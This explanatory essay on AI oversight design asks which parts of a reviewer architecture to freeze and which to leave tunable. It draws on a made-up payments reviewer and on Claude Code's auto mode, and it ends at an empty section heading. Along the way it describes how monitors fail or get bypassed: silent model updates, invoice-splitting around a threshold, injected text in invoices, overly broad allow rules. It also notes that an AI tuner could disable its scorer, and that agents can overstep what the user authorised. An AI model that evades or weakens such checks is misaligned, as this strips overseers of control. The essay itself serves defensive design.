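# Which Parts of an AI Oversight Architecture to Freeze and Which to Leave Tunable

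## The parts of an oversight architecture and what freezing one means

An oversight architecture is the set of models, rules, permissions and people that check what an AI system does, and the connections between them. Companies build these architectures around agents, which are AI systems, mostly based on large language models, that act through software tools and can therefore delete a database or pay an invoice. Usually, a second model called a reviewer does part of the checking by reading what the agent proposes to do and returning a verdict.

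The people who run an oversight architecture soon want to change it, often because the reviewer stops too many harmless actions or the provider retires the model the reviewer runs on. Some changes are routine and others could undo the protection, so the builders have to decide in advance which parts to freeze and which to leave tunable. A common proposal is to freeze who checks whom, who may approve what, and the form of a verdict, while leaving the prompts and their tone tunable. Judging this proposal requires knowing what each part does and what freezing it achieves.

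### An invented example: paying suppliers

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent handles supplier payments. It makes 2,000 payment requests a day, and 20 of them should be stopped because, for example, the invoice is a duplicate or lists a fraudster's bank account. A reviewer reads each request alongside the invoice and the supplier's record. It returns a decision (allow or stop), a risk level (low, medium or high) and a reason in one or two sentences. Payments above 10,000 dollars and payments rated high risk all go to a person in the finance department, whatever the reviewer's decision. For all other payments, the reviewer's decision stands.

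The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer allows. If it allows 2 of the 20 bad requests, its miss rate is 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. If it stops 99 of the 1,980 good requests, its false-alarm rate is 5%. A reviewer with these rates stops 117 payments a day, but only 18 of them should be stopped, because good requests are so much more common than bad ones.

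Both rates count the reviewer's own decision, even where a person looks at the payment afterwards. This convention has to be explicit because it can change the results. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one layer of fixed rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, and scored them twice, once counting a referral to a human as a catch and once counting it as a miss. Changing the scoring reversed five of the study's conclusions.

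A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's safety case might claim that the agent can pay bills of up to 10,000 dollars without a person's approval, based on the measured miss rate and the most that one bad payment can cost. Such evidence does not stay valid indefinitely. An illustrative table in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, includes a major model change that invalidates one piece of evidence outright and causes one claim to lapse.

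### The parts

Topology means which component checks which, in what order, and what each one sees. In the example the order is agent, reviewer and sometimes a person, and the reviewer sees the invoice and the supplier's record but no account of the agent's reasoning. What the reviewer sees is a design choice. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of arranging checks around seven coding models. In one pair of designs, a separate critic received either the agent's changes alone or the changes plus a record of the agent's whole run. Adding the record raised the average gain over the baseline from 6.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one coding benchmark but lowered it from 6.6 to 3.9 on another. How information travels also affects whether errors coincide, even when every worker uses the same model and prompt, according to *Engineering Reliable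 Coding Agents* (2026). For example, two reviewers that read the same faulty summary will tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

An authority boundary is the limit on what a component may do or approve without asking another. The payments agent may request a payment but cannot release one, and the reviewer alone can approve payments of up to 10,000 dollars. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority may only shrink each time one agent hands work to another, so that no agent can pass on a power it lacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that deployers should make the boundary explicit and open to audit, because otherwise it is only implied by the list of tools an agent happens to have. It also argues that the approver needs to see the operation, its arguments and the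 sources that influenced the request, not just an "allow this action?" box. For a payment, those sources would include the email that asked for a new bank account.

The output schema is the fixed set of fields a reviewer must use to give its verdict, along with the values each field allows. The payment software can send every "high" to the finance department only because the risk level must be one of three words. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a fuller schema, in which a safety evaluator returns a score, two measures of uncertainty, the thresholds in force and a version identifier. The evaluator cannot block actions. A separate enforcement layer reads the fields and applies the risk policy, halting an action when either measure of uncertainty reaches its limit.

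A threshold is the value at which the treatment of a case changes. The example has two thresholds, 10,000 dollars and the rating "high". The dollar figure also marks the limit of the reviewer's authority, so a company that makes all its thresholds tunable makes that limit tunable too, perhaps without noticing.

Policy text is the plain-language rules that tell the reviewer what to block or allow. One of the company's rules might read: "Stop any payment to a bank account that changed in the last 30 days, unless someone has confirmed the change by telephone." The rest of the reviewer's prompt describes its role, gives worked examples and specifies the answer's format. Changing this part of the prompt can also change some verdicts. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a test in which the same judge model read the same 300 conversations under two prompts.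 The second prompt asked for a different output format and for the reasoning before the label. The verdicts matched in 92% of cases, and the paper attributes the other 8% to ambiguous conversations. When another model replaced the judge, agreement was somewhat lower, between 77% and 90%.

Tone is how the prompt addresses the reviewer and how the reviewer words its reasons. It may be the safest part to leave tunable where only people read the reasons, but where another model reads them, the wording can affect that model's judgment independently of the technical points. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, took critiques that an older and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Opus had written of the same research papers, removed the scores, and had a third model rate the papers from the critiques alone. The acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower with the newer version's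 critiques. Rewriting the critiques to keep every technical point but drop the evaluative language narrowed the gap to 24 points.

The reviewer model is a specific version of the trained network that produces the verdict, together with its settings, such as how random its output is. A model's harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it.

The last two parts check the others and judge nothing in daily operation. The test set is a collection of cases with known answers, which here would be past payments that finance staff have marked as good or bad. It is called an anchor set when it stays fixed and the company reruns it to see whether the reviewer has changed. The people in the architecture need testing too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends slipping known-bad items into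 the stream of approvals and counting how many the human overseers catch.

The logs record what each component did. Reid and colleagues want them to cover actions, handovers between agents and intermediate outputs in enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct the sequence. A log is worth little if someone can edit it undetected. In a hash-chained log, each record contains a fingerprint computed from the previous record, so removing or reordering a record creates a mismatch. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses such a log to record every proposed change to a set of simulated credit-checking agents before the change takes effect.

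### Three strengths of freezing

People call a part frozen in several different situations, and these come apart as soon as somebody tries to change it.

In the strongest form of freezing, the software blocks the change. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of personal assistants with revisable instructions, lets an update alter named blocks of the prompt but keeps the model's weights, the runtime code, the tools and the authentication fixed. Akhtyamov draws a similar line and would pin the model by a digest, a fingerprint of the exact file that a substitute would not match. Akhtyamov's experiments use no language model, so the pin is still only a design commitment. The payments company could store its 10,000-dollar limit where neither the agent nor the people who edit prompts have write access. Whoever can redeploy the payment software could still change the limit, so the company should know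 who that is.

A weaker arrangement is to require approval for changes. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) sketches a specification for an AI adviser on drug doses in which a new version goes live only after the medical director and the head of information security sign off. This is weaker because someone may be able to make a change without following the procedure. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought theories of "white genocide" in South Africa into its responses. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes", and promised further checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

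The weakest form of freezing is custom, where nobody changes the part because nobody has had a reason to. Many prompts seem to be in this state. Kumar and Jha informally surveyed agent frameworks and published documents, and found that individual engineers typically edit system prompts ad hoc, without the version control, review or sign-off that a production database would get. A structured survey is still to come. A prompt managed this way may keep the same wording for a year, but an engineer could still change it next week.

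A part is fully frozen when it can be changed only through a stated approval procedure, and software or permissions block every other route. Without that protection, people can bypass the procedure, as xAI found. Malomgré and Simoens' design combines approval with protection. It releases corrections and threshold changes to the safety evaluator as signed, versioned batches with test evidence attached, and the signature allows the receiving software to reject an update that skipped the procedure. A tunable part can be changed based on measured results without reapproving the whole system, though it can still have a version history and limits on how large a change can be.

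### Frozen wording and frozen behaviour

Suppose the company freezes the reviewer's prompt in this full sense. It has then fixed a text. What it wants to hold steady is a pattern of verdicts, and a verdict depends on more than the text:

verdict = f(S, P, M, x)

Here S is the structure around the reviewer, including what the reviewer sees and the form of its answer; P is the prompt, including its policy text; M is the model; and x is the payment request. The miss rate is the share of "allow" verdicts among the bad requests that arrive. It depends on S, P, M and the mix of incoming cases, and freezing the prompt fixes only P.

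Guo's main comparison shows most clearly how much the model matters. Successive versions of commercial models reviewed the same submissions to a machine-learning conference under the same prompt. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, the share of papers rated for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and no paper moved up. Reviewing papers differs from stopping payments, so the size of the shift may not carry over. The prompt and model also interact, which is harder to plan for, because an instruction tuned on one version can have no effect, or a different effect, on the next. On a smaller sample of papers, adding a sentence that told the model to accept roughly the top 30% left Opus 5.5's acceptance rate at 12% but raised Opus 4.6's from 82% to 92%.

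Newer versions don't always get stricter, either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) replaced three open-weight judges with their successors and kept everything else the same. One successor was more lenient. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores but made no difference to the older version.

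A frozen threshold has the same problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states and flag a prompt when its score passes a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then updated the language model. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The same increase would take the payments company from about 20 harmless payments stopped each day to about 300.

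The company may not learn that the model has changed. A provider's release is not a change event inside the customer's institution, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, so ordinary change control does not catch it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), drawing on interviews with 20 developers of software-engineering agents and a survey of 80 more, calls the result "change nothing, change everything". Asking for a model by name offers limited protection. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and received another in 50 of 112 batches; in 36 of those, the only trace was a field recording which model had served each call. Even a dated name may not guarantee the same model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none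 of eight identical runs in June, under the same dated model name. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though it is a single case. Even when the model stays fixed, Akhtyamov notes, an identical harness can behave differently because decoding settings drift, a tool returns different data or the contents of a retrieval system change.

A change in the incoming cases can also affect how well a frozen part performs. The clearest evidence comes from a checker that contains no model. The rule layer in Yang's tests consists of 174 text patterns, which always give the same answer to the same input. It missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9% in another, drawn from areas such as cloud credentials and databases that the rules did not target. The 6.1% is somewhat too low as an estimate, because the developers had patched the rules against that collection. A learned system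 can also perform worse when its inputs change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a policy for deciding which requests a classifier should answer. About 6% of the requests in the original test pool were outside its subject. When that share was 30%, the unchanged policy was right on only 75.3% of the requests it accepted.

In the payments example, suppose that 15 of the 20 bad requests each day are duplicate invoices, all of which the reviewer stops, and 5 have altered bank details, of which it misses 2. Its miss rate is 10%. Then fraud attempts increase and suppliers send fewer duplicate invoices, so the daily 20 become 5 duplicates and 15 requests with altered bank details. If the reviewer still misses two in five of the requests with altered details, it now lets 6 bad payments through each day, and its miss rate rises to 30% even though its prompt, model and thresholds haven't changed.

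## Deciding which parts to freeze

Every frozen part makes the system slower to improve, and freezing doesn't guarantee steady behaviour, so builders need a reason for each part they freeze. Five questions supply most of the reasons:

- Can software outside the model enforce it?
- Does the safety case rest on it?
- Would someone notice a bad change before it did harm, and could they undo it?
- Does the person who tunes it gain from loosening it?
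- How much better does the system get when people tune it?

A part is a strong candidate for freezing if software can enforce it, if the safety case depends on it, or if the tuner has an interest in loosening it. There are reasons to leave it tunable if mistakes are easy to detect, if they are easy to reverse, or if tuning brings a large gain. These criteria sometimes conflict, and the builders then have to weigh them. Most of them go back to work on software design and computer security in the 1970s, when engineers wanted many people to be able to change a system without breaking its protections.

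### Enforcement outside the model

Suppose the reviewer's prompt includes the instruction "Never approve a payment above 10,000 dollars." That limit holds only if the model follows the instruction every time, even when an invoice contains text designed to make the model ignore it. If the payment software sends every payment above 10,000 dollars to the finance department, the invoice's text can't change where the payment goes.

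Hydra, an experimental operating system from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, is the classic example of this approach. Its designers wanted ordinary user programs to decide how the machine shared out its processors and memory, but they assumed that any such program had bugs and might be malicious. In *HYDRA/C.mmp*, Wulf, Levin and Harbison (1981) call their solution the separation of policy from mechanism. User programs decided who got what (the policy), and the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, provided the operations that carried out those decisions (the mechanism). A bad policy program could serve its own users poorly, but the kernel stopped it from damaging other programs or taking over the machine.

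Calling a user program for every scheduling decision would have been too slow, so the kernel ran a simple scheduler and the user program set its parameters, such as each process's priority and the length of its turn. Wulf and colleagues call this a "parametrized policy", and it is a forerunner of parts that people may tune within a limit. In the payments example, the finance department could choose the threshold above which a person reviews a payment, but the payment software rejected any threshold over 10,000 dollars.

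Some policy always remains in the mechanism. Levin and colleagues wrote in their 1975 paper on Hydra that the kernel kept only as much policy as it needed to settle competing claims on the hardware fairly. Arpaci-Dusseau, Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues (2003), in *Transforming Policies into Mechanisms with Infokernel*, object that nobody can separate policy and mechanism cleanly in practice. Even adding a waiting program to a queue requires deciding where it goes. Whoever chose "allow" and "stop" as the only values in the payments company's output schema also made a policy decision, because the reviewer has no way to hold a payment until someone telephones the supplier.

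Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues draw a more practical distinction between limits, which user programs can't get around, and preferences, which they can influence with some extra work. In their example, a file system gives large files the fastest part of the disk but also caps each user's share of it. A program with a small file can pad the file to get a fast spot, but it can't exceed the cap. An AI agent might get around a 10,000-dollar payment threshold in a similar way, by splitting an 18,000-dollar invoice into two payments of 9,000. The threshold would then be working as a preference. A daily cap on total payments to each supplier would be harder to avoid.

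Tallam applies the idea to AI agents. In Tallam's architecture, an instruction hidden in a document fails if it calls for an action the agent has no authority to take, however persuasive the wording. These checks are fast, taking less than ten microseconds per decision in a trial version of the policy engine, although Tallam leaves a test of the full system to later work. Salapa (2026), in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, would control access through the credential, the digital pass an agent uses to log in to each company system. The agent can make any request within the access its credential gives. This control is too coarse for payments unless the credential also includes the 10,000-dollar limit.

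Judgment can't move outside the model in this way. If a fixed rule could tell a fraudulent invoice from a good one, the company wouldn't need the reviewer. Software can enforce who sees a payment, in what order, and which answers count as valid, but it can't guarantee that the answers are good, so the company has to measure their quality.

### What the safety case rests on

The company's safety case rests partly on the 10,000-dollar limit. Two bad payments get past the reviewer on an average day, so the company stands to lose at most 20,000 dollars that day. If someone raises the limit to 50,000 dollars and the miss rate stays the same, the possible loss rises to 100,000 dollars. The limit therefore needs protection, as does everything that determines the miss rate, including the model, the policy text and what the reviewer sees. The tone of the reviewer's explanations to finance staff doesn't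 affect the possible loss, so it doesn't need this protection.

Working out what depends on a part is an old problem in software design. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the conventional design, each step was a separate module, and the modules shared tables in memory. Changing how those tables packed their characters meant changing every module. In the alternative design, one module stored the text and the others requested characters from it through a few functions, so a programmer could change the packing without changing the other modules. Parnas recommended identifying the design decisions that are likely to change and hiding each one behind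 a stable interface.

The output schema is an interface of this kind. Payment software that reads only the decision and the risk level will work with any model and prompt that can fill in those fields. However, a new model could return correctly formatted verdicts and miss three times as much fraud, and the payment software would still run without an error. The people who rely on the safety case might not notice the change unless somebody measures the miss rate again.

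Parnas's paper weakens the case for freezing as much structure as possible. Parnas lists formats among the decisions likely to change, and recommends hiding the order of processing inside a single module because that order varies so much. He also criticises his own preferred design, which required the module that produced the rotations to deliver them in a set order. The other modules didn't need that order, and requiring it ruled out some reasonable ways of building the module. By the same reasoning, the payments company should freeze the two fields that its software reads and leave the length of the explanation open.

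### Noticing a bad change and undoing it

If the reviewer becomes too strict, unpaid suppliers will soon complain. Raising its false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% stops another 99 good payments a day. But if its miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, nobody may notice until an audit, because only two more bad payments go out each day among nearly 1,900 good ones.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains this asymmetry. People normally don't try to get at things they shouldn't, so a flaw that would let them through stays hidden. The paper recommends "fail-safe defaults", under which the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody reports, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through unnoticed. The payment software should therefore treat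 a missing or malformed verdict as "stop".

Daily use won't reveal that a reviewer has become too lenient, so the company has to test for it. The tuner's own prediction of what a change will do is a poor substitute for testing, at least when the tuner is an AI system. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent repeatedly rewrote the harness of another agent that did coding tasks. With each edit, the first agent predicted which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. It correctly predicted about half of the fixes but only 11% of the new failures, compared with 5% for random guessing.

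Undoing a change may not undo its effects. Lin and colleagues recorded each edit separately in a version history, so their software could reverse any edit that didn't work. The payments company can restore an earlier prompt just as easily, but it may never recover money the agent has already sent. If the bank held the agent's payments overnight before releasing them, the company could tune the prompt much more freely.

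People need the logs and the test set to detect a bad change in any other part. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of break-ins could replace prevention, and found that few computer systems relied on one because a clever attacker can erase the traces. The company should therefore freeze its logs, even though changing them wouldn't affect any verdict.

### Who gains from a looser setting

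When a finance manager's bonus depends on paying suppliers on time, every false alarm can threaten it, while a missed fraud may surface months later in someone else's budget. Even an honest manager could therefore keep concluding that the reviewer is too strict and loosening it. The manager may still be the best person to tune the prompt, having seen the most invoices, but someone else should then control the test set and decide the permitted miss rate.

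Dividing the work this way fails if the manager can change the division. Saltzer and Schroeder ask how to establish whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on up the chain. Similarly, a manager who can't edit the $10,000 limit but can add a friend to the group that edits it has a good deal of control over the limit. For the most important settings, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, which works like a lock that needs two keys held by different people.

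An AI system that tunes a harness can have the same conflict of interest. Lin and colleagues gave their editing agent no write access to the program that scored the tasks, the recording software or the model settings. With that access, the editing agent could have raised the score by disabling the scorer or giving the coding agent more reasoning time.

### Where tuning pays

Lin and colleagues found that the gains for coding agents did not lie in prompts, although the proposal to freeze structure and tune prompts assumes that they do. They began with a bare harness whose only tool ran shell commands and kept the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fixed. Over ten rounds of edits, the success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then took components from the finished harness and put each into the original on its own.

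| Added to the original harness | What it contained | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One shell tool | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about tricky cases | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A larger shell tool that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | Code that forces a check before the agent finishes | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
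| All four | The finished harness | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The prompt alone did slightly worse than making no change. This test may understate its value a little, since the agent needed the other components to follow many of the prompt's rules. A success rate near 70% on 89 tasks also has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so chance could explain the prompt's two-task loss and perhaps the gain from memory too. The same tasks were also used for tuning.

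Added separately, the three helpful components gained 11.1 points in total, but the finished harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think several components pushed the agent towards the same final checks, which used up its turns. The gain a builder measures from tuning one part may therefore change when the other parts do.

The paper also concludes that structure carries over to new work better than written advice does, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs not used in the tuning, the finished harness solved 75.6% and the original solved 75.2%. Two rival methods that mainly add text to the prompt solved 74.6% and 74.2%. The best and worst results differed by only seven repairs. The difference in token use was clearer. The finished harness used 12% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the original,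 while the rivals used 11% to 29% more. The harness also raised success on the tuning tasks by 5 to 10 points when three other developers' models ran it. But Lin and colleagues moved the whole harness, including the prompt, in all these tests, so they didn't measure how well each component would carry over on its own.

Other evidence suggests that editing a prompt can help a lot, especially when the edit makes it shorter. On a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%, according to OpenAI guidance quoted in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

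A payments reviewer probably depends more on the text of its prompt than a coding agent does, because it makes one judgment, has few tools, and gets the rules it applies from the prompt. Guo's tests showed that adding one sentence can shift some models' verdicts. But rewording the prompt can't give the reviewer facts it lacks. If it misses altered bank details because it can't see whether anyone phoned the supplier, it needs access to the call record, which is a change to the topology.

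Changing the topology can help or hurt, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found when they gave a critic the full record of the agent's run. *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) lists several research systems, including GPTSwarm, that tune both the agents' prompts and the connections between them. HarnessNet itself keeps the connections fixed and gives each agent its own optimiser, which can edit only that agent's harness. Its gains were comparable to those from a single optimiser with access to every agent. This is some evidence that restricting what each optimiser can edit sacrifices little performance, but it doesn't show whether changing the connections helps more than changing the prompts. Builders who want to know which matters more for their own reviewer will have to try both against the same test set.

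### Three places to draw the line

Freezing the structure and tuning only the text makes the result practical for people to review. Salapa wants large companies to run the same unmodified harness everywhere and let each team edit only an instructions file and a configuration file. To audit 50 agents, the company would read 50 instruction files and no new code. Software can also keep the structure fixed more reliably than anyone can keep a model's judgment fixed. But the text of a reviewer's prompt defines what counts as a bad payment, so someone who can edit it freely can undo the protection without changing the structure.

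A smaller frozen core would include only the evaluator, the permissions and the logs, leaving everything else tunable. Lin and colleagues did something close to this. Their editing agent could rewrite tools, memory and the arrangement of helper agents, but it couldn't change the scoring. The argument for a small core is that these parts keep every other change measurable and limited in its effects, so the tuner can change whatever else brings gains. A small core also fits Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

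In an oversight architecture, the evaluator that needs freezing is the test set and the rule for scoring it, not the payments reviewer. The reviewer evaluates the agent, but it is also what people want to tune. The permissions must also cover which payments may skip the reviewer. Otherwise a tuner could send payments around the reviewer without changing it.

Some builders would rather freeze nothing for good and test every change. They can argue that any part may turn out to be wrong, and that a mistake lasts longer if it is frozen. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly follows this approach. Cat Wu, a team member, told Willison that people once reviewed every change to the code. The team then dropped human review for files where an automated reviewer was catching every issue. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test collection so that later versions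 of the automated reviewer have to catch it.

This approach depends heavily on the tests. Tests based on past incidents can miss new kinds of fraud, and Wu said that even with a large collection of tests, the team isn't completely confident that a given prompt change is an improvement. The same team requires a named owner to approve any change to the system prompt and the most critical changes to the core product. Testing every change also works only if the tuner can't quietly edit or skip the tests, so the builders still have to freeze a small core consisting of the tests and the release procedure.

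Freezing a small core is the best supported of these positions, provided the builders also freeze whatever else their safety case relies on. For the payments company, that includes the model version and the substance of the policy text, which are not part of the evaluator, the permissions or the logs.

### Whether fixed structure ages badly

A common objection to freezing is that designers build structure around one model's weaknesses, and that structure gets in the way of the next model. Thariq Shihipar, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that the team had cut the system prompt by 80% for its newest models because examples and prohibitions that had helped earlier models were constraining later ones. The team also replaced specialised search tools with ordinary shell commands. Salapa similarly objects to workflows that fix in advance which step handles which sub-task, because they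 fail on any case the designer didn't foresee. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the finished harness gained 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used for tuning but only 2.3 at the settings just below and above it. They attribute the smaller gains to step and time limits fitted to the original setting.

Most of these examples concern aids, which make up for something a model can't yet do and become a burden once it can. A limit on authority instead caps the damage from an error or a deception. If a person must approve payments above 10,000 dollars, the rule limits how much money one bad payment can lose without review, and that loss would be just as large with a better model. A better model may make errors so rare that the company wants a higher limit. The company can then measure the new miss rate and take the result through the approval procedure. A fixed mechanism can also make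 the parts built on it easier to replace. *A split operating system architecture for data center servers* (2024), a Stanford dissertation, still separates policy from mechanism for this reason, moving policies out of the kernel so that engineers can upgrade them independently.

The history of security gives this reply some support. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that separation of privilege and least privilege (giving a program only the access its job requires) had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation (checking every access) had not caught on. Sending every payment through the reviewer is a form of complete mediation, so the payments company should expect that someone will eventually ask to let trusted suppliers skip the check.

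The reply is less convincing when applied to the order of the checks. A human step that catches many errors today may add little once the AI reviewer is more accurate than a tired member of the finance staff. The company can freeze the order now but should set a date to reconsider it.

### Sorting the payments example

The questions lead to four treatments. Software applies an enforced part to every payment, and neither the agent nor the people who tune the reviewer can alter it, though the company can through its approval procedure. Where software can't guarantee a part's effect, a change requires a rerun of the test set and then approval from someone who doesn't do the tuning. Other parts can be tuned within a limit, and a few can be tuned freely. The policy text and the output schema each need to be split between treatments, because some of their contents matter much more than others.

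| Part | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10,000 dollars on payments without a person's approval | Enforced | It caps the loss in the safety case, and software can apply it without any judgment. |
| Every payment goes through the reviewer | Enforced | A route around the reviewer would make its miss rate irrelevant. |
| Decision and risk-level fields | Enforced | The payment software acts on them, and can treat an invalid answer as "stop". |
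| Logs | Enforced | People need them to trace bad changes, and a tuner might gain from altering them. |
| Reviewer model and its settings | Changed by approval | A new version can give different verdicts under the same prompt. |
| What the reviewer sees | Changed by approval | The gains may be large, but extra information can also make verdicts worse. |
| Rules in the policy text about what to stop | Changed by approval | They define a bad payment, and a looser rule may do harm before anyone notices. |
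| Test set and scoring rule | Changed by approval | They need new cases as fraud changes, but the tuner would gain from easier ones. |
| Wording and worked examples in the reviewer's prompt | Tunable within a limit | Tests can catch a bad edit before release, so edits may go ahead while the measured miss rate stays at or below 10%. |
| Sum above which a person also looks at a payment | Tunable within a limit | Finance staff can lower it to suit their workload, but software refuses any figure above 10,000 dollars. |
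| The payments agent's own prompt | Tunable within a limit | The outside checks still apply, but a big change could send the reviewer unfamiliar cases, so the company watches the mix of requests. |
| Tone and length of the reviewer's reasons | Free | Only people read them, and no software acts on them. If another model starts to read them, they need a limit. |

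## Where Claude Code and Codex draw the line

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, run commands on a developer's computer. Both used to ask the developer before running a risky command. In March and April 2026, the two companies introduced modes in which a second model reviews these commands instead, so they had to decide which parts of that reviewer customers could change.

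Users were a weak check on Claude Code before the model reviewer replaced them. They accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse a dangerous command. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The model reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might do better on their own code. But the testers' refusal rate also fell as they worked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

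### The checks that come before the model

Claude Code's mode is called auto mode. It puts every proposed action through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The program checks the action against rules that the user or the organisation has written.
2. It approves most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without review. Some protected files, such as those that hold Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
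3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

The rules in the first step are mostly text patterns, such as "any command that starts with `npm test`", and the program applies them without consulting a model. Anthropic states that instructions in a prompt shape what the agent tries to do but don't change what the program allows. The program checks deny rules first, then rules that require a person's approval, then allow rules, and a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

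An organisation can put deny rules (`permissions.deny`) in its managed settings, which administrators distribute and developers can't override. The program refuses a matching action before the reviewer reads anything, and neither a developer's request nor an edit to the reviewer's policy can reverse the refusal. This is the same kind of enforcement as the 10,000-dollar limit in the payments software, and it is just as coarse, because a pattern matches how a command is written, which doesn't always show what the command does. Anthropic recommends an operating-system sandbox when a restriction on file or network access has to hold however the command is written.

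Allow rules can weaken the arrangement, because a command that matches one never reaches the reviewer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Users had loosened this setting until it protected very little, so Anthropic has in effect frozen it in auto mode, which suspends these broad rules while it runs and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules stay in force.

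### The template and the four lists

The reviewer's prompt is a fixed template. In March it had three slots for customers' own text on what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The template contains the instructions on how to work out what an action really does, how to tell whether the user authorised it, and in what order to apply the rules.

Anthropic also fixed the reviewer's input, which includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving these out stops the agent from arguing its case and keeps hostile text in a file or web page away from the reviewer. When the engineers added the explanations and outputs, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only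 the commands, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The three slots have since become four lists, which Anthropic describes in its settings guide.

| List | Contents | What overrides an entry |
|---|---|---|
| `hard_deny` | Actions to block in all circumstances, such as sending private data outside the organisation | Nothing |
| `soft_deny` | Destructive or risky actions, such as deploying to production | An `allow` entry, or an explicit request from the user |
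| `allow` | Exceptions to `soft_deny` | A `hard_deny` entry |
| `environment` | The code stores, domains and services that the organisation trusts | Does not apply, since this list only defines what the other rules treat as inside or outside |

In short:

block = hard_deny or (soft_deny and not allow and not explicit request)

A request counts as explicit only if it names the action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. A force push overwrites the shared history of a project's code.

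All four lists are written in ordinary prose, and a model decides whether an action fits an entry. The reviewing model should apply a `hard_deny` entry whatever the user says, but it might still fail to recognise an action that the entry describes. An organisation gets more certainty from `permissions.deny` if it can express the prohibition as a pattern.

Claude Code takes the lists from the developer's personal settings, the organisation's managed settings and options given when the program starts. It ignores them in two settings files inside the project folder, `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json`, because whoever supplied the project's code could otherwise supply the reviewer's exceptions too. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code stopped taking the lists from the second file only in version 2.1.207. The reviewer does read CLAUDE.md, the file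 in which a team writes instructions for the agent. A team that edits CLAUDE.md is therefore also tuning its reviewer, and should review those edits with that in mind.

### Settings that undo the protection

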